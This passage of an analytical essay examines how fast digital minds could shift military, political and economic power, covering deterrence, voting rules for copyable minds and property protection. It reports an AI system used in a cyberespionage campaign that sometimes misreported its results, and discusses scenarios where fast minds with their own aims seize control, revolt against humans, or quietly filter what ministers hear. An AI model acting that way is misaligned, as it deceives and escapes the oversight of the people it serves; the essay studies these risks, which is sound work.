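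Governments have been stricter about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons than of other weapons. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A later government could drop either policy, and neither gives a leader more time to decide. A prime minister with five minutes will mostly have to trust whatever system sorted the warnings. Weapons that can survive an attack would help her more, because she wouldn't have to respond before the missiles land.

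### Four years that become four thousand

A head start in research works differently, because the fighting has not begun. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If the leader in such a race could run emulations at 1,000 times human speed, those four years would become 4,000 subjective years. Salamon hoped that researchers would use the time to make AI safe, but a government could use it to develop weapons.

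Each fast researcher would have 4,000 years to think, but only four years of computing, manufacturing and testing. Salamon points out that computers would seem slow to fast minds. At a ratio of 1,000, a simulation that takes a day would keep its designer waiting for almost three subjective years. She counts this as an advantage, because researchers could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing. But it would seriously handicap a team that needed to simulate a thousand versions of a warhead, as would the wait for furnaces, test flights and machine parts.

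A better measure of the head start is how much technology would advance in that time. If fast minds made technology as a whole advance 1.5 to 10 times faster, four years would bring six to 40 years of ordinary progress, while the rival would make four. The table assumes that the two countries start level and that the rival gets fast minds when the head start ends.

| Acceleration | Leader's progress in four years | Lead after a four-year head start | Lead after a six-month head start |
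|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 years | 2 years | 3 months |
| 3.3 times | 13 years | 9 years | 14 months |
| 10 times | 40 years | 36 years | 4.5 years |

A lead of 36 years in weapons would be formidable. When an American-led coalition attacked Iraq's army in 1991, many Iraqi tanks were 1950s designs, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. Gaps of two years are common between opposing armies. The lead would also have to last. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen American plans, and software is easier to copy than a bomb.

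A better weapon still has to be built after it has been designed. The American atomic bomb project spent about nine-tenths of its money on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium, and less than a tenth on developing and building the bombs themselves. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about eight years to get from keel-laying in 2009 to commissioning in 2017. If fast designers had a four-year head start and finished a perfect carrier design on the first day, a shipyard working at that pace would be only about halfway through building the ship when the four years ended.

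So the leader would benefit most from weapons that need little construction. It could put better guidance software into missiles it already had, or find ways to jam enemy radars with existing transmitters. The largest gains would probably come from cyberattacks, which need no manufacturing once the code is written.

### Fighting over computers

The military analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed, whereas logistics slow physical war. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer in January 2003, infected about 90% of the machines it could reach within ten minutes. No administrator could have organised a defence in that time. But slow defenders can survive a fast attack if they have prepared for it. Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw that Slammer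 exploited six months earlier, and anyone who had installed it was safe.

AI systems can now carry out much of a cyberattack themselves. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic describes a hacking operation it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several per second. People stepped in at four to six points in each campaign, such as to approve moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Claude also sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. This is the company's own account of its product, but it matches the prediction by hyperwar's supporters that people would set the aims and give a few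 approvals while software did the rest.

Defenders may need far longer to learn who attacked them than the attack itself takes. Suppose AI agents break into a company's network over a weekend, and their owner takes another week to discover that its agents were responsible. A government under attack might have to decide whether to strike back, and at whom, well before it could find out whether a human had ordered the attack.

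A society of emulations would live, work and house its soldiers on computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask what would happen if attackers could easily take those computers over. One of the paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins". An invader could erase the emulations on a captured computer without damaging it, then use it to run copies of its own soldiers. Each success would immediately enlarge the attacking force, whereas ordinary conquest destroys part of what the conqueror wants and leaves a hostile population.

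Eckersley and Sandberg consider several other ways speed could add to the danger. Human leaders might lack the time to negotiate or decide wisely once emulations were acting much faster than they could. Humans who saw emulations gain power and drive down wages might attack them first. Groups of emulations that distrusted one another might mistake defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and a faster pace would leave less time to correct the mistake.

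Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that the outcome depends heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over processing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour open research because they see some reasons to think that computers can be made secure. In that case, open publication would make the technology safer, presumably because no single country would have it alone. If nobody can secure computers, openness might be more dangerous, since it would also arm whoever was most willing to attack.

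They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make the first emulations slower or fewer and give everyone else more time to adapt. They are less confident that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them would help, since that would mean a larger population of emulations at the start.

A year after the paper came out, Peter Eckersley was less reassuring about security. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), he said that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every level, but that nobody did because such machines are less convenient. Armed forces might accept the inconvenience, but hospitals, water companies and phone makers probably would not, so an attacker could do great harm to a country even if its army was perfectly secure. Fast minds could help attackers find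 flaws to exploit and defenders find flaws to repair, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed.

Emulations may never be numerous enough for these scenarios to happen as described. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that they are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for mental work. Theft would still matter, because an attacker who captures a data centre can run copies of an AI system on it as easily as copies of an emulated soldier.

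### Factories, fuel and distance

Allen and Husain count Blitzkrieg, the fast German style of attack in the Second World War, among the earlier transformations of war. It is a good test of what speed can do. In May 1940 German tanks crossed the river Meuse and reached the Channel a week later. French commanders, who relied on telephones and couriers, kept sending orders for a front that had already moved. France surrendered after six weeks, although it had as many tanks as Germany and many of the French tanks were better.

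A year later the same methods failed against the Soviet Union. German forces again moved faster than their opponents could respond and took around three million prisoners in 1941. But their trucks wore out and their fuel ran short over a thousand kilometres of bad roads, while the Soviet government moved factories east, out of reach. In 1942 those factories built more than twice as many tanks as Germany did. Speed had been enough to defeat an enemy whose capital was a few days' drive away, but the Soviet Union had the space and industry to survive its first mistakes.

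Faster thinking would not have moved the German fuel. If an army needs two hours to plan an advance and ten to carry it out, instant planning only cuts the total from 12 hours to ten. Amdahl's law sets the same kind of limit for research. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to strike bombers at several Russian air bases. The strike was over within hours, but President Zelensky said that preparing it had taken more than 18 months. Much of that time must have gone on smuggling and waiting rather than thinking.

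Fast minds are also vulnerable to attack, since an ordinary missile can destroy their data centres or the power stations and cooling systems that keep them running. The fastest minds would be the most exposed, because their hardware has to be compact. Their owner could protect them by spreading copies over many sites, but distant copies would wait longer for each other's replies, so an army of them would lose some coordination.

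A rival might attack the data centres that run fast minds before any war had begun. If a government believes that another country's research will soon let that country disarm everyone else, waiting looks dangerous. The leading country could promise not to misuse its advantage, but rivals would find this hard to believe when the advantage grows every month and nothing would force the leader to keep its promise. The more decisive a rival expects a lead in fast minds to be, the more reason it has to bomb the data centres before the leader can prevent it.

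Fast minds would have a greater advantage in war if their industry were fast too. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, starts from Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks and argues that one country could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. The arithmetic supports him if the forecast is right. A country with an economy half the size of its rival's, doubling once a month, would draw level after one month and be 32 times as large after six. The rival could no longer rely on its territory and factories to outlast early defeats, as the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. But this advantage comes from faster production rather than faster thought, and it requires factories that can copy themselves within weeks, which nobody knows how to build.

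### Weapons that survive a first strike

Even a country with 32 times the industry has to consider nuclear retaliation. Most nuclear powers try to keep some weapons where no first strike could destroy them all, especially on submarines. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* argues that few leaders would attempt a disarming strike unless they were completely certain it would succeed, and that AI cannot provide that certainty.

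Such a strike would be difficult even with a high chance of destroying each target. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. At 99% for each, there is still a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine may carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. But the chances may not be independent. A research lead of several decades might include a way to detect submarines anywhere in the oceans, which would expose all of them at once. The attacker would still need enough weapons in place to exploit that discovery, and could not rehearse the strike.

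Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast improvement in AI could create dangerous periods before rivals had time to adapt. But they note that armed forces take much longer to test an invention and change their doctrine than researchers take to produce it. Scharre similarly sees the contest between the United States and China as a race to adopt AI more than a race to spend on it, since AI makes up only about 1% of the American defence budget. Specialists disagree about what more general AI would do. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, examines whether it would overturn the nuclear balance or mostly give destructive power to more actors.

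The United States held the only nuclear monopoly in history, the same four-year lead that Salamon multiplies, and did not use it to conquer the world. Winter-Levy and Lalwani credit ethical and political restraint. Scarcity probably mattered too, since the country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and the Soviet army was very large. The case shows that a lead in design can fail to bring dominance, but it is weaker evidence of how a government would behave if it also had a large lead in production.

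Shulman raises a different doubt about deterrence. He imagines two powers, either of which could wipe out the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to the retaliation. Human citizens would see a 90% chance of death as a disaster, but a group of emulations who are copies of one another, and who care about the group's aims and not their own survival, might accept it because new copies could replace the dead. Threatening to kill them would then deter them very little.

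The replacements would need hardware to run on, however. Shulman supposes that the survivors build it with the spoils of war, but a power that has just been wiped out leaves few spoils, and the retaliation would fall on the attacker's own chip factories and power stations. A rival who understood this would target the hardware. Shulman's scenario also works only if the emulations answer to nobody who fears death. As long as human leaders could veto a strike, deterrence would work on them as it does now.

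### Commanders and their machines

Speed alone could win a missile engagement or cripple a badly defended network, and it might decide a campaign between evenly matched armies. It could not hold territory against a distant enemy with factories and surviving nuclear weapons. A country that combined fast minds with rapidly growing, automated industry might well dominate the others if they didn't attack it early and could no longer retaliate. Premise 4 is therefore true of some kinds of fighting now, but would be true of whole wars only under conditions that don't yet exist.

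At first, the winners would be human commanders. People still run the mines, power stations and weapons plants that digital minds depend on, so they could soon cut off the electricity to a fast mind that disobeyed. Shulman describes how a ruler could make emulated soldiers unusually reliable. The ruler would save a copy of one trusted person, test it exhaustively in staged situations, staff the whole army with copies of it, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its views had time to drift. Such a ruler would no longer need the consent of thousands of officers, whose refusal has stopped many coups and some massacres. The same method could protect a democratic constitution, if whoever controlled the copies wanted that.

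This seems harder to do with trained AI systems. Developers can copy and test a system as often as they like, but they can't start from a person whose loyalties they already know. Their tests show how the system behaves in situations they thought of, but wars also produce situations they didn't anticipate.

Even perfectly obedient machines could reduce their commander's influence. Suppose a general's digital staff gives her three options every minute, each with a short explanation, after studying the battle for 16 subjective hours since her last decision. She can choose any of them, but she can't tell what the staff left out or check its reasons before the next minute is up. She would keep more control over decisions she can make slowly, such as whether to fight, what to demand and when to stop. But she would be less free to stop if the enemy's machines could exploit a pause.

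If machines also came to run industry, a human leader's remaining power would depend on their obedience, because she would need other machines' help to carry out any threat to cut off their electricity. Fast minds with aims of their own could then take control, and no human army would be quick or well supplied enough to take it back. If the machines stayed loyal, a few people at the top would hold more military power than any general before them, while the legislators and voters meant to supervise them would still work at human speed.

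## Office, votes and discussion among minds of different speeds

Slower humans could lose political influence without a war or any plot to exclude them. People shape most decisions by taking part in the discussions that lead up to them, and a fast mind that talks to a slow one spends most of its time waiting. If fast minds carried on with their work while they waited for humans to answer, humans would miss much of the discussion.

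### The cost of waiting for a reply

When each reply depends on the one before, the slowest participant sets the pace. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a one-minute wait for a human's answer lasts 1,000 subjective minutes, or nearly 17 hours, for an emulation. Suppose several emulations and one human need ten rounds of talks to settle a clause in a budget. If the human takes a minute each time, the emulations spend almost a subjective week waiting. Without him, at one subjective minute per round, they would finish in 0.6 seconds of real time. If he asks for eight hours to sleep before answering, he delays them by eleven subjective months.

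Emulations could avoid the boredom of waiting for humans by slowing down, since Hanson expects them to change speed by moving to different hardware. At human speed, a one-minute wait would feel like one minute. But during an hour-long meeting, the emulation's fast colleagues would live through six weeks, and their discussion would have moved on by the time it returned. It could instead send a slow copy of itself to the meeting and keep working. The copy would listen attentively to the human, but it would no longer know what the fast emulations were deciding.

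Fast minds would still wait if they needed a human's signature, money or vote. They would have good reason to ask rarely, put everything into one message and recommend an answer. The human would receive a finished proposal, with replies to likely objections, and could accept or refuse it but would have had no part in writing it. A law requiring human consent would therefore protect people's power to refuse proposals better than their power to shape them.

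The problem is much milder at lower ratios. A mind that thinks ten times faster than a person experiences ten minutes for each minute it waits, which is no worse than ordinary office delays. With present AI systems, the number of agents matters more than their speed. If each of the 30,000 or so AI agents on Anthropic's internal platform asked a person one question an hour, and each answer took a minute, 500 people would have to spend all their time answering. A company in that position has a strong reason to let its agents settle more questions themselves, even if nobody there wants to give up control.

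### A society sorted by speed

In his chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to cluster at a few common speeds, each about eight times the one below. The typical emulation, at 1,000 times human speed, would be more than three steps above a human. An emulation one step higher, at 8,000 times human speed, would wait eight subjective minutes while a typical emulation thought for one, and five and a half subjective days while a human took a minute to answer. Emulations at the higher speeds could therefore work with those one step below them, but hardly with humans.

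Hanson puts managers in the faster layers, because a fast manager can coordinate more tasks and supervise more subordinates. Faster emulations would live in city centres, along with those whose work depends on many others, although the very fastest would often live on the outskirts. He expects speed to become a mark of status and the layers to form a class system. Emulations would give humans "gratitude, but not respect".

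Hanson also thinks strong central rulers would be more practical than they are now. A fast ruler could oversee more of the government in person and fill the posts that require the most trust with short-lived copies of herself. To reassure a suspicious citizen, she could use what he calls a safe. A copy of the ruler and a copy of the citizen enter a sealed computer, where the ruler's copy can reveal any secret. Only a yes or no leaves the computer, telling the citizen whether he would agree with the ruler if he knew what she knows. Biological humans couldn't send copies of themselves, so they would have to trust the ruler without this check.

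Terms of office would be hard to set for fast rulers. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries. If he is right, a president who started fresh and ran 1,000 times as fast as a human would become inflexible after a few months, and the state would need a dozen or more replacements before the end of a four-year term. If the constitution measured terms in subjective time instead, four years would pass in 35 hours, and human voters would face an election every day and a half.

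Hanson derives this picture from standard economics and social science, and assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Today's AI systems don't fit it well. The most capable models are among the slower ones, and developers often have such a model direct several faster, cheaper ones. If that continues, the models closest to the main decisions might be only modestly faster than humans, which would make it easier for humans to follow what was going on.

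### When voters can copy themselves

Copying removes much of the protection that elections seem to give slow people, whose votes count the same however long they take to decide. If the number of emulations doubled every month, as Hanson expects their economy to do, an initial 1,000 would grow to outnumber 10 million human voters in less than 14 months, well within a four-year term.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), describes the voting problem posed by a mind that can divide and merge at will. If every copy gets a full vote, the mind can divide before an election and choose the winner. If all the copies share one vote, those who want to go on living separately have almost no representation. They could regain it by merging, but that would end their separate lives and so might resemble a death sentence.

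An imaginary country with 10 million human voters and a billion emulations, all running at 1,000 times human speed, shows how much depends on the voting rule. The emulations are copies of 1,000 people whose brains were destroyed in scanning. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a "clan". A billion emulations is low by his standards. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, reports that he envisions possibly billions or even trillions of copies in each clan.

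| Who votes | Human share of the vote | Who wins a majority | How to exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mind equally | 1% | The alliance of clans with the most copies | Make cheap, slow copies before an election |
| Every original person, with copies sharing one vote | 99.99% | Humans | Create new minds and register them as originals |
| Every mind, in proportion to its running speed | 0.001% | Whoever pays for the most computing | Rent extra hardware while the count lasts |
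| Biological humans only | 100% | Humans | Influence the voters instead of outnumbering them |

Equal votes for all minds would favour clans willing to make many copies of themselves. Because the cost of an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, a party could run a thousand voters at human speed for the price of one typical worker. Hanson concludes that this rule "works badly".

The LessWrong forum discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* includes several proposed fixes. One would make new copies wait to vote until they had diverged from the original, as children have to wait 18 years. But an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week, so a party could still create voters during the campaign. If the wait were 18 calendar years, the emulation would live through 18,000 subjective years, and its mind would become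 useless long before it could vote.

Governments could also limit copying itself. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would allow limits on the political power of illegal copies, so that nobody gains by making them. A mind could then lose rights because of what its maker did. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested punishing the maker instead, by giving the maker's property and rights to the illegal copy. Another pointed out that an emulation that copies itself has no reason to care more about the original than about the copy, so the threat might not deter it.

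Giving each original person one vote would keep humans in control. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest a version in which anyone who makes duplicates has to share voting power with them. In the imaginary country, the average emulation would have a millionth of a vote, and the billion minds who did most of the work would have 1,000 votes between them. They would be outvoted, much as the humans would be under equal votes, but would have far more power to change that. The rule also fits trained AI systems badly, because they have no original person. If each model counted as one original, a developer could gain thousands of votes by training thousands of slightly different models.

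Votes in proportion to speed would remove the incentive to make copies for extra votes, since one emulation at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as 1,000 emulations at human speed. One can also argue that the rule is fair, because a faster mind lives under each government for more subjective years. But speed costs money, so the rule would give more power to the rich, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion noted. Another replied that money already buys political influence in other ways, some of which might be cheaper than speed. Hanson thinks speed-weighted voting is feasible but would require intrusive monitoring, because officials would have to know how fast every mind was running, even on private computers.

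Restricting the vote to biological humans would be easy to administer but hard to defend. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. In their view, two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They still allow different rules for the two, and their test is whether people would accept a rule for themselves if they had the same powers. They expect that humans who could duplicate themselves would amend their constitutions to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". Restrictions on copied votes therefore pass the test, but a rule that took the vote from a woman because she had moved from a brain to a computer, without making any copies, would fail it.

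Shulman and Bostrom also consider designing most new digital minds to want to preserve human rights and privileges. Humans could then be safe even as a small minority, as long as each generation of minds passed this wish on to the next. Parents and schools also try to instil values, but they can't choose a child's convictions in advance, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether it is ethical to engineer consent in this way. The arrangement would protect humans' interests better than their influence, because they would depend on the majority's goodwill.

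If digital minds could vote, a secret ballot would be hard to guarantee, because someone else may own the computers they run on. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines software that resets a whole digital community to an earlier state if a new group comes to power, so the residents could vote the government out and then forget that they had done so.

None of the four rules treats all minds equally and also leaves humans with a majority. One possible compromise is to give digital minds one chamber of parliament and humans another, each with a veto. Humans would formally have a veto, but their chamber would still be too slow to take part in most of the bargaining.

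### Groups of copies that act as one

Under any voting rule, people who act together have an advantage over people who don't. Shulman argued in 2010 that emulations could act together far better than humans. He called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each was ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. A ruler could get a loyal army by copying one tested person and replacing each copy before its views drift. The same method could supply a civil service or a political party.

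Shulman expected economic competition to produce such groups. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for one short task, then delete that copy and start another. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations who wanted to survive as individuals would resist deletion, while members of a superorganism would agree to it. If competition had already pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, groups with even a modest advantage could outbid everyone else for computers and become most of the population. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it.

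Some people might accept deletion on these terms. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question covered only a successor, not a copy who lives on while another is deleted. But he adds that a soldier who would die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

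Ordinary parties and governments put much of their effort into getting people to do what they agreed to do. Supporters stay at home on election day, officials leak documents, and ministers look after their own careers. A group of copies with the same aims would have fewer of these problems. They could also often guess each other's answers and skip discussions that other groups would need. Shulman imagines a state with one such official for every resident, which could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny in the same detail.

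He also describes a use in diplomacy. Two states that distrust each other could send joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies from both sides, into each other's most secret sites. The inspectors would report any treaty breach in a short public message. The two governments would then return them to an earlier saved state, so they could not carry military secrets home. Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen, which is one reason governments limit where they may go.

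Ordinary law would constrain these groups less. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the threat of personal punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die for the group, so courts might have to target the group's goals or its creators. A group spread over several countries could survive a crackdown in one of them. Bostrom and Shulman add that campaign finance laws rely on people finding it hard to coordinate. If the law limits each donor to $1,000, for example, a million copies with one purpose could legally give $1 billion in total.

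### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that shared values help people coordinate, but doubts that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks beyond a fairly small scale. Parts of one brain share values more closely than members of a family do, and a firm's staff share them more closely than a nation's citizens do. He sees the same pattern in the evolution of species, where winners have often enforced loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones.

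According to Hanson, Shulman seems to picture a mind's values as a small file that anyone can copy into every part of a large system, but values may be bound up with everything else a mind has learned. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and detecting and correcting the differences could be expensive. An organisation can prevent this by repeatedly going back to one saved mind, but then it loses most of what the copies have learned and ends up with a generalist who is worse at each job than a specialist would be. Hanson also suspects that selecting for extreme loyalty would reduce something else, such as mental agility, because evolution has already had a long time to make humans good team members.

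Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before it was copied that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. A copy could keep this bargain without loving the group. A superorganism would need property rights anyway to protect itself from outsiders, and applying the same rules among its own members would cost little more. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than humans do, but that Shulman's argument does not show they would grow to include a whole civilisation.

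One reader, commenting under the post, points out a gap in this reply. Members of a superorganism may need to share only the belief that the group's orders matter more than their own lives, rather than values in general. They could then differ in skills, tastes and opinions and stay loyal. Armies and religious orders have achieved something similar among quite varied people, although both have had mutinies or schisms.

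Hanson's objections are persuasive against the idea that a single group would run the world, but they are less reassuring for slower humans, who could lose an election to a much smaller group. In his book, he expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust identical twins, and shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of cities and firms. He and Shulman therefore disagree mainly about how large the blocs would become and how much their members would sacrifice for them. A clan with a million loyal votes would be a formidable party in a country of 10 million humans.

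### Loyalty that has to last a thousand years

Speed makes loyalty harder to maintain. For minds running 1,000 times faster than humans, staying united for one calendar year means staying united for 1,000 subjective years, longer than almost any human state has kept its constitution. A week of talks with human officials would feel like 19 years to a negotiator, who might by then see things quite differently from the copies who sent him.

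Shulman's solution is to replace the copies often. If each one served for a subjective month, the group would have to replace it every 44 minutes, or about 12,000 times a year. Each new copy would have the original's convictions but would learn about later events only from notes. Whoever wrote the notes could steer even a perfectly loyal official by choosing what to leave out.

The saved mind would also go out of date. A copy loyal to a party in January might not approve of what the party stood for in December, after a year in which fast minds had changed the economy and the government. The group would have to update the saved mind from time to time, and whoever chose the new version would in effect choose the beliefs of every official. The struggle for power inside the group would continue, but it would be concentrated on a few decisions about which mind to copy.

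Testing also has limits. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. An emulation that meets an unusual temptation, such as an invitation to join a coup, would suspect a test and behave loyally. This could work well unless conspirators found a way to prove to each other that the situation was real, and identical minds could all be convinced by the same proof.

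### Influence without a vote

Emulations would probably demand political rights. They would remember voting, paying taxes and perhaps holding office, and many would have relatives who were still biological citizens. If a government refused them the vote, it would be taking away a right they considered theirs.

Trained AI systems have no such memories, and their developers have commercial reasons to keep them out of politics. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She can't vote, own property or sign contracts, and her developer doesn't let her form political views because they might annoy customers. If her mind is that human-like, this treatment wrongs her. But her developer could make the wrong less obvious by designing her not to want to take part in politics.

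Whether AI systems should have political rights might not depend on whether they are conscious. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a full member of society needs a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without feeling anything. They don't think current systems have both, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. They also reject simply giving systems that had both the same rights as humans, partly because personal identity and survival work so differently for AI systems.

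AI systems could have a great deal of influence long before this is settled. If a ministry used one to sort letters from the public, summarise objections to a bill and draft the options, the minister would be no better able than a general with a digital staff to notice what it had left out. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* predicts that the potential influence of AI agents on lobbying, and even on voting, will grow as they become part of more connected systems.

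Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* illustrates the danger with an Isaac Asimov story in which machines secretly prevent people from making decisions the machines consider harmful. The people affected never find out why their plans failed or how to appeal. Today's AI advisers could have a similar effect without intending it. If a system regularly left one kind of objection out of its summaries, ministers would stop hearing it, and the people who had raised it would not know why.

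AI systems also have by default some of the uniformity that Shulman's ruler would have to arrange. Each new conversation can start from the same trained model, so the model's dispositions don't drift between conversations, although systems that keep long-term memories may lose some of this uniformity. Bostrom and Shulman note that if an AI's goals make no reference to itself, its copies will all have the same goals. But if a developer overlooks a bad disposition in a model, every ministry that uses the model gets a copy with that disposition.

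Voters would find such an adviser harder to remove than a bad minister. It holds no office, so no election or vote of confidence can remove it, and the opposition may rely on the same model. A government can still switch to another system if it has kept enough people who know how to do the work during the change. If the system gained political rights, the government would lose even that option. Forethought supports working out which rights digital minds should have, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving those minds more legitimate power.

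## Whether law and property would protect slower humans

People who lose their influence over government may still own houses, shares and savings. If courts kept protecting that property, marginalised humans could live comfortably among more numerous and faster digital minds. Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, economists at George Mason University, disagree about how long this protection would last.

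### Hanson's retirees

Hanson expects humans to earn almost nothing from work once emulations are common. An employer who can rent an emulation for the cost of its hardware won't pay a human more to do the same job, and that cost could fall below what a human needs to live on. But humans would at first own everything the new economy grew from. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) points out that if the economy doubled every week, an investor's portfolio would too. Even with monthly doubling, $10,000 in shares would be worth about $41 million after a year.

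People who owned nothing would miss out on this. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his similar forecast that capital would earn all the income and people without capital would depend on charity or redistribution. The guide mentions a proposal for governments to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18, which they couldn't sell for a certain period. Governments would have to do this early, because if share prices doubled every month, someone who invested the same sum six months later would end up with one sixty-fourth as much.

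All this assumes that emulations would respect human property. Hanson hopes they would because younger workers don't rob retired people, who produce little and own a good deal. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted in Caplan's Econlib review (2016), he says that taking retirees' property would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone else relies on, and that workers have many social ties to retirees. Emulations might hold back for the same reasons if they used the same systems as humans, or closely connected ones, and still had social ties to them.

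The comparison holds best for the legal reason. If emulations kept their savings in the same funds as humans and a law cancelled the human-owned shares, every emulation would learn that a majority can cancel shares. Some emulations would also be retired, running slowly and living on their savings once they could no longer compete, and they would have particular reason to worry.

In other ways retirees are much safer than slower humans would be. Workers expect to grow old, while Hanson concedes that emulations would not expect to become human. Retirees also vote in large numbers. Emulations' social ties to humans might fade. After a calendar year at 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would have lived a thousand subjective years since it knew its human brother. But if employers kept starting fresh copies from the original scan, each copy would remember him as if they had seen each other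 recently.

### What human owners would control

Caplan objects to calling such humans marginalised. He argues that nobody would call foragers marginalised if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, even if they never ran a company. In a rejoinder on Econlib, he compares human owners to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who have no reason to feel sidelined just because other people assemble the cars.

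Hanson answered a similar point in the comments under the review by asking how much control shareholders have over public companies. A difference in speed would leave them with even less. If a company's managers ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would experience 1,000 years between annual meetings. By the time shareholders had read a proposal to merge with a rival, the managers could have run the merged company for several subjective years.

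Human owners could lose wealth to fast digital managers without any change in the law. If the economy doubled every month, a portfolio that grew with it would gain only about 0.8% per subjective year for a manager running 1,000 times faster than a human. A 1% annual fee is ordinary today, but charged per subjective year it would take more than the whole gain. Owners could avoid this by paying fees per calendar year, but they would have to notice the subjective-year terms before signing.

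Humans could also become very rich while their share of the world's wealth shrank. Suppose the economy doubles each month, but human holdings grow only 1.9-fold because of taxes, fees and spending. After two years, humans would be almost five million times richer, yet their share would have fallen from 90% to about 26%. They would have kept their property but lost most of the influence that Caplan expects it to bring.

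### Docile workers or a revolt

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan says he thinks the outcome depends on what kind of minds people build. He says humans will stay in charge of politics and business if the machines are psychologically like robots, but that machines with human psychology will probably do terrible things to the first humans who live alongside them.

Employers would choose whom to copy, and he thinks they would pick docile, humble workaholics with little life outside their jobs. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson quotes Caplan's view that people would treat these copies as slaves, which would make at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book wrong.

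Hanson doubts that selection would go so far. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and were still recognisably like us. He also argues that employers who want creativity and initiative seldom get them through threats. Caplan replies that this evidence comes from workers who were free to quit, while Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. But that example weakens Caplan's own reassurance, because people who obey out of fear have a strong motive to turn on their masters when they can.

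Docile machines would also protect some humans better than others. A perfectly obedient workforce would not seize its owner's property, but it might help its owner seize everyone else's. The claim that humans would remain in charge could therefore be true only of a few hundred owners.

### A small risk repeated many times

Caplan's case for a revolt by human-like emulations is mainly arithmetic. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of dispossessing humans, the chance would be around 40% per calendar year, because so many generations would pass. His figure implies about 100 generations a year, so if a generation lasts 25 subjective years, emulations would have to run about 2,500 times faster than humans. At 1,000 times human speed, only 40 generations would pass each year and the chance would be 18%.

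The argument can be written as a formula:

risk = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*kT*</sup>

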